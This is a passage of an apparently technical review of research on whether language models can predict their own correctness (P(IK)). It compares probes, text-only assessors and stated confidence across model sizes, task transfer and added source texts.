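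The larger models ranked questions better, but their untrained judgments were still unreliable. The 32-billion-parameter model had a J above 0.5 for 92% of the questions it got right, but also for 62% of those it got wrong. The 3-billion-parameter model had the opposite fault, with a J above 0.5 for only 32% of the questions it got right and 8% of those it got wrong. Anyone using J to decide when a model should decline to answer would need a different cut-off for each size.

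Differences between model families can matter more than size. In the second run, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters had an untrained AUROC of 0.525, compared with 0.724 for the Qwen model with 3 billion. Llama 3.1 8B got 74% of the questions right in the main comparison, more than any of the Qwen models, yet its untrained AUROC was only 0.672. Knowing more answers doesn't guarantee a better yes/no judgment about them. These models differ in their pretraining text and later tuning, so it isn't clear what causes the differences in AUROC.

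All of these figures come from models that Fu and colleagues had not taught new facts. Doing so usually made the models' judgments worse, including those of the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Llama at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters

A difference-of-means probe uses a model's activations and doesn't require the model to judge anything, so it might show a size trend that doesn't depend on how well the model handles a yes/no question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that their signal was strongest and most consistent in the largest model they tested, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The closest smaller model in the study is Llama 3.1 8B.

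The table gives AUROCs for probes trained on TriviaQA. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose one layer per model using separate trivia questions. They also report the best-performing layer for each test set, except the questions about when notable people were born.

| Test questions | 8B, chosen layer | 70B, chosen layer | 8B, best layer | 70B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.803 | 0.821 |
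| Which country a city is in | 0.732 | 0.880 | 0.783 | 0.890 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.794 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.722 | 0.708 | | |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.858 | 0.835 | 0.901 | 0.979 |
| GSM8K | 0.534 | 0.499 | 0.548 | 0.625 |

With the layers chosen on trivia, the larger model does clearly better on cities and medals and slightly better on TriviaQA. It does worse on the other three sets, but the differences on birth years and arithmetic are no larger than the variation between test folds (standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.018 for birth years and about 0.03 for arithmetic).

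The choice of layer seems to explain the arithmetic result. The layer chosen in the 70B model was layer 76 of 80, close to the output, but the trivia-trained direction worked much better on arithmetic at layer 32. With the best layer for each test set, the larger model leads on all five sets that allow the comparison. Choosing a layer by its test score inflates the results for both models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues searched a similar number of layers in each, testing every second layer of the smaller model and every fourth layer of the larger one.

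Even so, this pair is weak evidence about the effect of size. The larger model is a later version tuned to follow instructions, while the smaller one is a plain language model. Either difference could change the activations or which questions the model gets right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out that they had the resources to test only one model of this size, so it is unclear whether the result is typical.

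Among the other models in the study, the probe did not consistently predict better for larger ones. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.796 for Mistral 7B and 0.735 for a 32B model that DeepSeek made from Qwen. On the city questions, its AUROC was 0.880 for both Mistral 7B and the 70B model. A convincing comparison would apply the same probe to several sizes of model from one family with the same tuning, such as the Qwen2.5 series.

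Instruction tuning is an especially likely explanation for the results from the pair's stated percentages. On TriviaQA, these percentages had an AUROC of 0.502 for the 8B model and 0.580 for the 70B model, and on arithmetic 0.623 and 0.913. A plain language model has not been trained to follow a request for a percentage. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has had that training, reached 0.643 on TriviaQA, higher than the 70B model, which is ten times its size.

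### What frontier models state about their chances

Outsiders can't train value heads or probes on the best-known commercial models, but they can ask a model how likely it is to succeed and then see whether it does. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

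Their first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks of BigCodeBench. They asked each model for the probability that it would succeed at a task, and separately had it attempt the task. They set the reasoning budget to zero for models that can write hidden reasoning before replying, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before stating its confidence.

Barkan and colleagues looked for a trend by ordering the models within each family by their average score on four tests of general ability. This is a better measure than parameter count, which most developers of commercial models don't publish, but it means that any trend concerns capability rather than size itself. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. In the Llama and GPT families, the more capable models were no less overconfident and no better at ranking.

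The Claude models were the exception, as their overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and their AUROC appeared to rise. But they started from a low level, and most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so the improvement might be partly catching up.

A model's estimates could be poor because it has no experience with the kind of task. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering each model a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the results of those it had accepted. They chose the contracts so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one, which meant that accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per contract.

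Equal success rates make the models easier to compare, because a strong model can't score better just by succeeding more often. Over the nine contracts, AUROC rose somewhat for most models but fell for several smaller ones. Some of the strongest models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5, earned much more by the end, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts. They improved little at telling good contracts from bad ones. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after the model was shown that it had failed about half of the time.

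*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report on the forum LessWrong, reaches a more favourable conclusion about newer and larger models. It covers 11 models, from Claude 3 to Claude Sonnet 4 and including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3. Each model plays a game in which it either answers a question itself or hands it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The aim is for the team to get as many answers right as possible, so a model does well if it delegates the questions it would get wrong. The researchers had already recorded each model's answers outside the game.

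The experiment used difficult science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The short-answer versions are closer to P(IK), because a model that can see the options may recognise the right one. In the original formats, delegating made eight of the 11 models more accurate on GPQA (multiple-choice), but only two on SimpleQA (short-answer).

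The main score for comparing models is the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether its recorded answer was right. It is 1 if a model answers exactly the questions it knows and 0 if there is no relationship. The highest value was 0.32. After adjustment for surface features of the questions, larger and more recent models generally showed a stronger relationship, but Claude models did better than their general ability would suggest, Gemini models did worse, and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* attributes part of these differences to the training models receive after pretraining.

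This correlation isn't a pure measure of ranking, because it also depends on how willing a model is to answer. Suppose a model knows 50 of 100 questions and ranks them all perfectly but answers only the ten it is surest of. All ten answers are right, yet the correlation is

(10 × 50 − 0 × 40) / √(10 × 50 × 50 × 90) = 0.33.

The same model's ranking would have an AUROC of 1. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated far too often, so their scores may understate how well they could rank questions. Differences in caution between old and new models could also be mistaken for differences in self-knowledge.

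The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Barkan and colleagues asked for probabilities on coding tasks, while the delegation game recorded decisions on science and trivia questions. Both found large differences between families and favourable results for Claude. Barkan and colleagues' measure, AUROC, suits P(IK) better because it ignores overconfidence, and their results are evidence against a general rule that newer and larger models discriminate better. Neither study includes a model from 2026, so they can't show whether the Claude trend has continued.

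### Why the size trend is hard to interpret

When each model predicts its own successes, changing the model size also changes the outcomes to predict. A 52-billion-parameter model knows many answers that an 800-million-parameter model doesn't, so the split between known and unknown questions differs between the two. This difference alone can raise or lower AUROC.

For example, suppose a test has 100 familiar questions, 100 less familiar ones and 100 obscure ones. A predictor that uses only these groupings, with no information about any particular model, gives every familiar question the highest score and every obscure question the lowest. The table shows its AUROC for three models with different success rates, counting ties as half.

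| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Obscure | AUROC of the same predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 50% right | 10% right | 0% right | 0.85 |
| middling | 95% right | 50% right | 5% right | 0.90 |
| strong | 100% right | 90% right | 50% right | 0.85 |

The predictions are identical in all three rows. AUROC is highest for the middling model because the groups match the boundary of its knowledge most closely. Someone who tested only the weak and middling models might conclude that prediction improves with size, or that it worsens if they tested only the middling and strong ones.

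A change in labels alone can substantially affect AUROC, as in the results for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' assessors. An assessor's input is the same whichever model it predicts, so its AUROC differs between models only because they get different questions right. On TriviaQA, the logistic-regression assessor had an AUROC of 0.852 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.759 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. This drop of 0.09 is about four times the probe's gain of 0.02 between the same two models. With boosted trees, the assessor's AUROC fell by 0.04.

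The assessor, which used only the text, predicted the larger model's successes less well than the smaller model's, while the probe, which used the activations, predicted them slightly better. This is some evidence of a real size effect, since it would be expected if the larger model's activations carried more information about its own knowledge. However, it comes from a single pair of models that differ in more than size.

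The way answers are marked can also change the labels, and it may affect small models more. Fu and colleagues found that the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 20% of questions right in their main comparison, but only 4.2% in the run that required an exact match. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68% and 61%. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, but small models probably fail more often to put a correct answer in the expected form. A predictor trained on those marks partly learns to predict when the model will fail to use that form.

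A larger model also understands questions better. It may recognise that a question about gymnastics at the 1948 Olympics is obscure, or that a calculation has an extra step, when a small model would not. This could help it predict whether any model, including a much smaller one, will answer correctly. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers fine-tuned every parameter, so a larger predictor also had more capacity to learn which topics tend to produce wrong answers. These advantages could fully explain why prediction improves with size, even if self-knowledge does not increase.

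### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the labels fixed while changing the size of the predictor. For example, they could use the marked answers of the 3-billion-parameter model to train predictors starting from the 800-million, 3-billion, 12-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. If AUROC kept rising up to 52 billion parameters, better reading would be the likely cause, because the largest model has no special access to what the 3-billion-parameter model knows. If AUROC was highest for the 3-billion-parameter predictor, that would point to self-knowledge.

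Repeating this with the labels of each model gives a full grid. Let A(i, j) be the AUROC when a predictor built from model i predicts the successes of model j. A simple approximation is

A(i, j) = rᵢ + tⱼ when i and j differ, and A(i, i) = rᵢ + tᵢ + s.

Here rᵢ is how well model i judges questions in general, tⱼ is how predictable model j's successes are, and s is the advantage of predicting oneself. The 2022 size trend includes only the cases where i and j are the same. It therefore shows the sum of all three terms, and no amount of data of that kind can separate them. With two models and all four combinations, the advantage of predicting oneself is

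s = ½ [A(i, i) + A(j, j) − A(i, j) − A(j, i)].

In an invented example, a 3-billion-parameter predictor has an AUROC of 0.80 on its own labels and 0.78 on those of a 52-billion-parameter model. The larger predictor has 0.86 on its own labels and 0.85 on those of the smaller model, so s is 0.015. Self-prediction scores rise by 0.06 with size. The larger model's better judgment of questions adds 0.065, and its successes being slightly harder to predict subtracts 0.005. Almost none of the trend would be due to self-knowledge, even though each model predicts itself slightly better than it predicts the other.

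Real results would be harder to interpret. Models of similar size often answer the same questions correctly, so a 12-billion-parameter predictor might do well on a 52-billion-parameter model's labels. The advantage s could also grow with size, in which case the formula gives the average for the two models. Comparing several sizes and analyzing the disagreement subset separately would help with both problems.

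Kadavath and colleagues exchanged labels between two models, but both had 12 billion parameters, so that experiment can't separate the causes of the size trend. They came closer with P(True), where they had models of each size evaluate answers written by models of other sizes. Larger models were better evaluators, and smaller models' answers were always easier to evaluate. For P(True), larger models are therefore better at judging answers in general, but their own answers are harder to judge, so a trend based only on self-evaluation would understate the improvement in judgment. P(IK) may behave differently, since its predictor never sees an answer.

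The equivalent P(IK) experiment would need little new data, because anyone who has already built predictors at four sizes has the marked answers for all four models. Completing the grid would take 12 more training runs. With open models such as the Qwen2.5 series, researchers could greatly reduce the compute for each run by training simple probes on frozen activations instead.

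## How the predictor does on kinds of question it was not trained on

To test how well their 52-billion-parameter predictor handles unfamiliar kinds of question, Kadavath and colleagues trained one version on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python function synthesis. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, so its school mathematics problems are out-of-distribution for both.

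### Five tasks and two training sets

| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python function synthesis | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
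| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The TriviaQA row hardly changes, so learning three more tasks did not make the predictor worse at trivia.

The predictor trained only on trivia had a higher AUROC on arithmetic (0.928) than on any other task, including trivia, but its Brier score on arithmetic was poor (0.194). On Python, its Brier score was better (0.164) even though its AUROC was much lower (0.687). It ranked the arithmetic questions in nearly the right order but gave them the wrong probabilities. After the predictor was trained on arithmetic, its Brier score on those questions fell to 0.042.

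Measured by how far AUROC exceeds 0.5, the trivia-trained predictor has 88% of the four-task predictor's ranking ability on arithmetic, 49% on Python and 30% on LAMBADA.

On LAMBADA, the predictor's Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues found that it gave uniformly low scores to these passages, even the many that the model could complete. For example, if a model knows 65% of the answers and the predictor always returns 0.2, the Brier score is 0.65 × 0.8² + 0.35 × 0.2² = 0.43.

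The paper doesn't explain why the scores were so low, but one of its sample passages suggests a possible reason. In the passage, a man makes a phone call on behalf of a deaf woman called Gloria, and the missing word is "Gloria". An unfamiliar name in a trivia question is a sign that the model won't know the answer, but unfamiliar names are normal in stories, and here the answer is in the text. A predictor trained only on trivia might still give the passage a low score because of the name.

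GSM8K is the only row that measures transfer for both versions of the predictor. AUROC rose from 0.624 for the version trained on trivia to 0.752 for the version trained on four tasks. Neither version was trained on GSM8K problems, so this is good evidence that more varied training helps. Calibration also improved, but the first version was mostly underconfident and the second was overconfident, so an upward adjustment that helped the first version's predictions would have made the second's worse.

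As Kadavath and colleagues warn, the Brier scores in this row are less informative because the model gets most of the problems wrong. It is unclear which of the added tasks helped. Arithmetic is an obvious candidate, since GSM8K problems require calculation, but finding out would require training predictors with each task left out in turn.

### Why the order can survive when the probabilities fail

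A predictor's probabilities depend on how often the model succeeded in the training data. Suppose the predictor picks up some signal x from a question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model knows the answer are

odds(known | x) = odds(known) × P(x | known) / P(x | unknown).

The first factor on the right is the overall success rate, expressed as odds. Training on trivia builds the trivia success rate into every prediction. If the signal means the same thing on a new task but the success rate is different, the correct logit for every question is

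z_new = z_old + ln(odds_new / odds_old).

Every probability is wrong without the correction. The correction adds the same constant for every question, so it doesn't change their order or the AUROC.

The constant can be very large. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the success rates of three newer models using 100 answers per question. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct got 93.3% right on GSM8K but only 1.9% on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, so its odds of answering correctly differ by a factor of about 710. If a predictor trained on GSM8K returned 0.99 for a SimpleQA question, dividing the odds by 710 would correct the prediction to about 0.12.

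Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on one set of questions and tested them on others. Their Brier score compares each prediction with the ground-truth fraction instead of a yes-or-no label, so a perfect predictor would score 0.

| Model | Right on GSM8K | Right on SimpleQA | SimpleQA Brier, trained on SimpleQA | SimpleQA Brier, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K Brier, trained on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
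| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 93.3% | 1.9% | 0.013 | 0.604 | 0.534 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6% | 3.1% | 0.031 | 0.518 | 0.437 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.8% | 3.9% | 0.026 | 0.863 | 0.853 |

The GSM8K-trained probe for gpt-oss-20b had a Brier score of 0.863 on SimpleQA. Always predicting 0.958, the success rate in the probe's training set, would give a score of at least 0.84, so the probe did no better than that constant prediction.

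A probe can also get a low Brier score without transferring well. The TriviaQA-trained probe for Olmo scored 0.040 on SimpleQA, but always predicting 0 would do better, scoring at most 0.019, because the model almost never gets these questions right. Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well between sets in the same domain, such as two sets of factual questions. They report only Brier scores for these transfers, so it is hard to tell whether the probes rank questions usefully or the two sets just have similar success rates.

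The format of a task can also shift predictions. A linear probe computes a weighted sum w · h of the activations h. If the activations for a new task all differ from those for trivia by the same vector δ, perhaps because the prompts are longer or contain numbers, every score changes by w · δ. This shift doesn't reflect what the model knows, and it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. LAMBADA's low scores look more like this kind of error, though its weak AUROC means the probe also ranked the questions poorly.

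Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide direct evidence that a probe can rank new kinds of question well even when its cut-off is wrong for them. For Llama 3.3 70B, their trivia-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.835 on arithmetic, but its accuracy was only 52.0% with a cut-off chosen on trivia. A probe and cut-off from arithmetic questions reached 94.3% accuracy. For Ministral 8B, accuracy on city questions likewise rose from 50% to 77% with a probe and cut-off from city questions.

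These accuracies seem to weight right and wrong answers equally. On GSM8K, the trivia cut-off gave an accuracy between 0.500 and 0.503 for all six models, even though the models solved 11% to 44% of the problems. With equal weighting, accuracy would be this close to 0.5 if nearly every score fell on the same side of the cut-off.

### What a few labelled examples can repair

If all the logits zᵢ are off by the same amount, adding a constant c to each can correct them. The average of σ(zᵢ + c) should equal the success rate on the new task. Twenty marked questions give that rate with a standard error of about 0.11 when the true rate is 50%, and 100 questions reduce the error to 0.05. This may be enough for a rough correction, but it is less useful on a task like SimpleQA, where Olmo would get only about two of 100 questions right.

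Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme example of a misplaced cut-off. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. The difference between its "yes" and "no" logits still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off on this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

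Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 82%. The examples shifted the logit differences to centre on the cut-off and mostly kept their order (a rank correlation of 0.79 with the original). Judging a proposed conclusion is closer to P(True) than to P(IK), but the yes/no score J could fail and recover in the same way.

A constant won't be enough if the predictions are also too spread out or too close together. Yang and colleagues corrected the yes/no score, computed from the question alone, using isotonic regression, which fits a probability to each score so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, it reduced the Brier score from 0.601 to 0.028. The rank correlation between prediction and ground truth was −0.056 before the correction and −0.060 afterwards.

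The correction fixed the probabilities, but the corrected predictor can't separate the SimpleQA questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. Its scores mostly indicate that the model will almost certainly be wrong. That helps in deciding whether to use the model on SimpleQA at all, but not in choosing which questions to give it. These fits also used hundreds to thousands of labeled examples, so they don't show that a few would be enough.

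AUROC limits how much recalibration can improve the Brier score. Suppose the model knows half of the questions, and the scores for known and unknown questions follow bell curves of equal width. With LAMBADA's AUROC of 0.606, perfectly calibrated predictions would have a Brier score of about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. With arithmetic's AUROC of 0.928, they would have a Brier score of about 0.11. The actual Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, so recalibration could have improved it a lot.

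Improving the ranking requires the predictor to be retrained on examples from the new task, as the four-task version was with LAMBADA. A simple probe may need only a few hundred examples, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results on trivia with 160.

Another option is to train the predictor on several kinds of question from the start, in the hope that it will also work on new kinds. Yang and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. These mixed probes did about as well on each set as probes trained on that set alone, but their results on other subjects varied. On the difficult science questions of GPQA, the mixed probe for gpt-oss-20b had a Brier score of 0.126, better than the probes trained only on TriviaQA (0.151) or only on GSM8K (0.227). For Qwen3-8B, the mixed probe scored 0.168, worse than both single-set probes (0.137 and 0.160).

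### Probes, question text and stated confidence on six models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested transfer across more models and more closely related tasks. They trained their difference-of-means probe on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on questions such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" and on birth years, Olympic gold medals, simple arithmetic and GSM8K.

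The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the six models, for the probe and two alternatives. The first is the logistic-regression version of an assessor trained on the same trivia using only the question's text. The second is the percentage each model stated when asked.

| Test questions | Assessor | Stated percentage | Probe | Models for which the probe was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1 of 6 |
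| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 6 of 6 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 6 of 6 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 5 of 6 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 2 of 6 |

The assessor did slightly better than the probe on familiar trivia but lost most of its advantage over guessing on other kinds of question. The probe kept nearly all of its ranking ability on questions about birth years and did better on questions about cities than on trivia.

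Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that the probe beat both alternatives on every unfamiliar set except GSM8K, but their figures include two more exceptions. Qwen 2.5 7B's assessor beat the probe on medals (0.622 against 0.586), and Llama 3.3 70B's stated percentages beat it on arithmetic (0.913 against 0.835). For Mistral 7B, the probe's lead on medals was less than 0.01.

Stated percentages were much less consistent than the probe. They worked fairly well for some models on cities, where Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.758. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.500 on both cities and medals, probably because it gave almost every question the same percentage.

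No method did well on GSM8K, where the highest AUROC for any model was 0.601. The prompt asked for the final number with no worked steps, whereas the model in the 2022 experiments wrote out its reasoning first, so the two GSM8K results concern different abilities. This difference could partly explain why the 2022 predictor transferred slightly better from trivia, with an AUROC of 0.624, but that predictor was also a larger model and was fine-tuned in full.

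The probe's failure on GSM8K comes partly from the direction it uses and the layer it reads. Picking the best layer for GSM8K raised the AUROC to between 0.55 and 0.68, though these figures are somewhat inflated because the layer was chosen using the test scores. Probes trained on GSM8K reached accuracies of 0.65 to 0.67, so the activations contain some information about whether the model will solve these problems.

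### Training on the narrower sets

The probe trained on TriviaQA may transfer because TriviaQA covers many subjects. To test this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on each of the other sets and tested it on all of them. Every probe got decent results on held-out questions from its own set. The probes trained on cities and birth years sometimes transferred well, but other combinations of training and test sets failed. The trivia-trained probe transferred best overall, except to medals and GSM8K.

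They also compared the directions using cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). The directions from the smaller sets were mostly orthogonal. The main exceptions were cities and birth years, which were more similar to each other and to the trivia direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that on some sets the probe learns cues that go with correct answers in that set and nowhere else. For medals, such a cue might be the sport or the decade.

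Nearly orthogonal directions can still share a signal. Suppose each narrow set gives a direction g + cᵢ, where g is a common signal and cᵢ is a cue specific to that set. If the specific parts are orthogonal to g and to each other, and three times as long as g, the cosine between two narrow directions is

1 / (1 + 3²) = 0.1.

The directions would look almost unrelated even though both contain g. In a varied set like TriviaQA, the specific cues would partly cancel out, leaving a direction closer to g. If the cues cancelled completely, the cosine between this direction and each narrow direction would be 1/√10, or about 0.32. This would explain why the trivia probe transfers best, though we still wouldn't know what g is.

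### A signal of knowing or cues that factual questions share

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues argue that the activations contain a transferable signal of the model's competence that is missing from the question's text. Their best evidence is that the probe beat the assessor on birth years and cities for every model.

Part of the assessor's weakness may come from its classifier, since a more flexible one fitted trivia more closely but transferred less well. Boosted trees did better than logistic regression on trivia (an average AUROC of 0.86 against 0.81) but worse on birth years (0.57 against 0.66) and cities (0.63 against 0.68). The probe uses a difference of averages, which is simpler than either classifier, so applying that method to the text embeddings would be a fairer comparison.

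A more important objection is that the shared signal could be fame. Among the birth-year questions Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. A question about A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored very high, but the model gave 1892 instead of 1882. The question about the wrestler Yokozuna had one of the lowest scores. Questions about famous people and cities are easier for almost any language model because those names appear more often in its training text. A probe that detected fame would therefore transfer between trivia, birth years and cities without measuring anything specific to one model.

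Public fame can't be the whole explanation, because Gottesman and Geva's probe predicted a model's accuracy on an entity much better than visits to the entity's Wikipedia page did. But page visits are a crude measure of how often an entity appears in training text, and models trained on similar text will tend to be familiar with the same names.

Results from other comparisons are mixed on how much activations add to the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with classifiers that use only features of the prompt, including one that also receives the question's category as a rough guide to difficulty. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correct answers than the best of these classifiers, a difference within the variation between test folds. On obscure questions, it was 2.5 points less accurate.

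The probe's lead was clearer, at 7.4 points, in predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper points out that this behavior depends only on the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

This fits another result from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Some of their models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and those questions had even lower scores than the ones the models answered wrongly. In training, both kinds of reply were labelled "wrong". The probe's direction therefore seems to track something related to the model's behaviour, such as confidence or familiarity, as well as accuracy.

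*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a larger benefit from activations on a different task, identifying what kind of capability a request needs. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that used only the text. Activations can therefore represent what a question demands better than those text features do. But knowing that a question needs several steps of reasoning helps predict any model's success, so this result is compatible with predictors relying on cues that are shared across models.

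The predictor does transfer between factual question sets, and the assessors trained on trivia don't reproduce this. Familiarity with the names in a question is probably a large part of the signal. That familiarity is a kind of self-knowledge only if it depends on what the particular model learned, since familiarity that is the same for every model just measures how hard the question is. Transfer results can't distinguish these two cases when a model predicts only its own answers.

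### Arithmetic and the number of digits

Visible features of the question are more likely to explain the predictor's result on arithmetic than on any other task, although this transfer seems the most impressive because calculations have so little in common with trivia. Kadavath and colleagues generated the arithmetic problems in 19 groups defined by the operation and the number of digits. The additions range from 4 plus 9 to 95,837 plus 27,060, and the multiplications from 4 times 9 to 423 times 740.

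These groups alone could produce a very high AUROC. Suppose a test has four equally large groups of problems, and the model gets 98%, 90%, 30% and 2% of them right, from the shortest problems to the longest. A predictor that uses only the group, and gives shorter problems higher scores, would have an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.928 for the 2022 predictor.

A trivia-trained predictor has never learned that long calculations are difficult, but it could give them lower scores because they contain rarer text. The number 95,837 appears much less often in ordinary text than the number 4, just as an obscure name appears less often than a famous one. A predictor that had learned to lower its estimate for rare text would therefore put calculations in roughly the right order. But rarity would not indicate where the model starts to fail, which fits the combination of good ranking and poor calibration.

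The assessors' results don't rule this out. Their AUROCs on arithmetic were below 0.5 for five of the six models, and 0.337 for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Reversing that last ranking would give 0.663, so the text embeddings evidently do distinguish easier calculations from harder ones. But the assessor couldn't learn from trivia which were which.

An assessor trained on arithmetic would show how well visible features can predict success once it has learned to use them. Computing AUROC separately within each group of questions, such as three-digit multiplications, would also help. A predictor that uses only the operation and digit count would fall to 0.5 within a group. One that stayed well above 0.5 would be using something else, though that might also be a visible feature, such as whether the numbers are round.

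## How source texts and hints change P(IK)

Most of the trivia and arithmetic questions in the experiments so far came without any text that could help answer them. In practice, a language model often has additional text, such as a document from a search engine or a partly worked solution. P(IK) should rise when this text makes a correct answer more likely. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles for trivia questions and hints for GSM8K problems.

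### A Wikipedia article before the question

The 52-billion-parameter predictor gave a P(IK) of 18% for the question about the rodeo hall of fame. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the same question, P(IK) rose to 78%. This multiplied the predicted odds of a correct answer by about 16, adding 2.8 to the logit. The article's first sentence gives the state's name and the date, May 6, 2013, so a model that can use the article needs to recall little.

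Kadavath and colleagues trained the predictor only on questions without source texts or hints. Ten unrelated examples came before each trivia question, which did little to train the predictor to look for the answer in earlier text, so the rise in P(IK) is a form of generalisation.

The researchers then repeated the comparison across TriviaQA, which supplies relevant Wikipedia documents for its questions. One prompt contained only the question, such as "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?", followed by "Answer:". The other introduced the article as background material, then gave an instruction to answer the question that followed. The researchers cut very long articles to 7,000 tokens so that the article and question would fit in the model's context.

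Average P(IK) was higher when the prompt included the article, and shorter articles raised it more than longer ones. Kadavath and colleagues presume this is because the relevant facts are easier to find in a short article. That may be right, but shortening the longest articles could also have removed the answer from some of them.

Long articles also tend to be about well-known subjects, for which P(IK) is probably high to begin with. Adding 2.8 to the logit raises a prediction of 0.18 by 0.60, but raises a prediction of 0.80 by less than 0.19, to about 0.985. Short articles could therefore produce a larger rise in P(IK) even if short and long articles shifted the logit equally. Comparing short and long articles for questions with the same starting P(IK) would remove this effect.

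### Whether accuracy rises by as much

Kadavath and colleagues describe the increases as appropriate, which requires the model's accuracy to rise by a similar amount when it has the article. They don't report its accuracy with articles, so the experiment shows that P(IK) rose, but not whether it rose by the right amount. For the rodeo question, a P(IK) of 78% would be too low if the model answered "Idaho" nearly every time after reading the article.

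One could check this directly by sampling 30 answers to each question with the article and 30 without it. For question i, let Δpᵢ be the change in P(IK) when the article is added, and Δaᵢ the change in the fraction of correct answers. If the predictor is well calibrated both with and without the article, the average of Δpᵢ equals the average of Δaᵢ.

Besides matching Δaᵢ on average, Δpᵢ must be larger for the questions where Δaᵢ is larger. Suppose the model answers each of two questions correctly 20% of the time, and P(IK) is 0.2 for both. The article supplied with the first question contains the answer and raises accuracy to 100%, while the article supplied with the second is useless and leaves accuracy at 20%. A predictor that then returns 0.6 for both questions matches the average change exactly but doesn't distinguish the useful article from the useless one.

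*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a similar experiment that did measure accuracy. Adding TriviaQA's supporting text raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning. For example, it is 0.50 when eight of ten answers share one meaning and the other two share another.

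A linear probe trained to predict high semantic entropy from questions without supporting text reflected this drop. Its predicted probabilities of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, fell when the text was present. The same kind of text tripled another model's accuracy, so a large rise in P(IK) was probably justified in 2022 too.

However, this probe used activations from the end of an answer the model had already written, and it predicted how varied the answers would be, not whether they would be right. For example, a model that copies the same wrong name from a misleading passage every time has a semantic entropy of 0.

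The Wikipedia experiment also seems to lack a control with an irrelevant article of equal length, so it can't rule out that the predictor might be responding to any encyclopaedic text, or to the introductory line about background material. A second useful control would be an article on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer.

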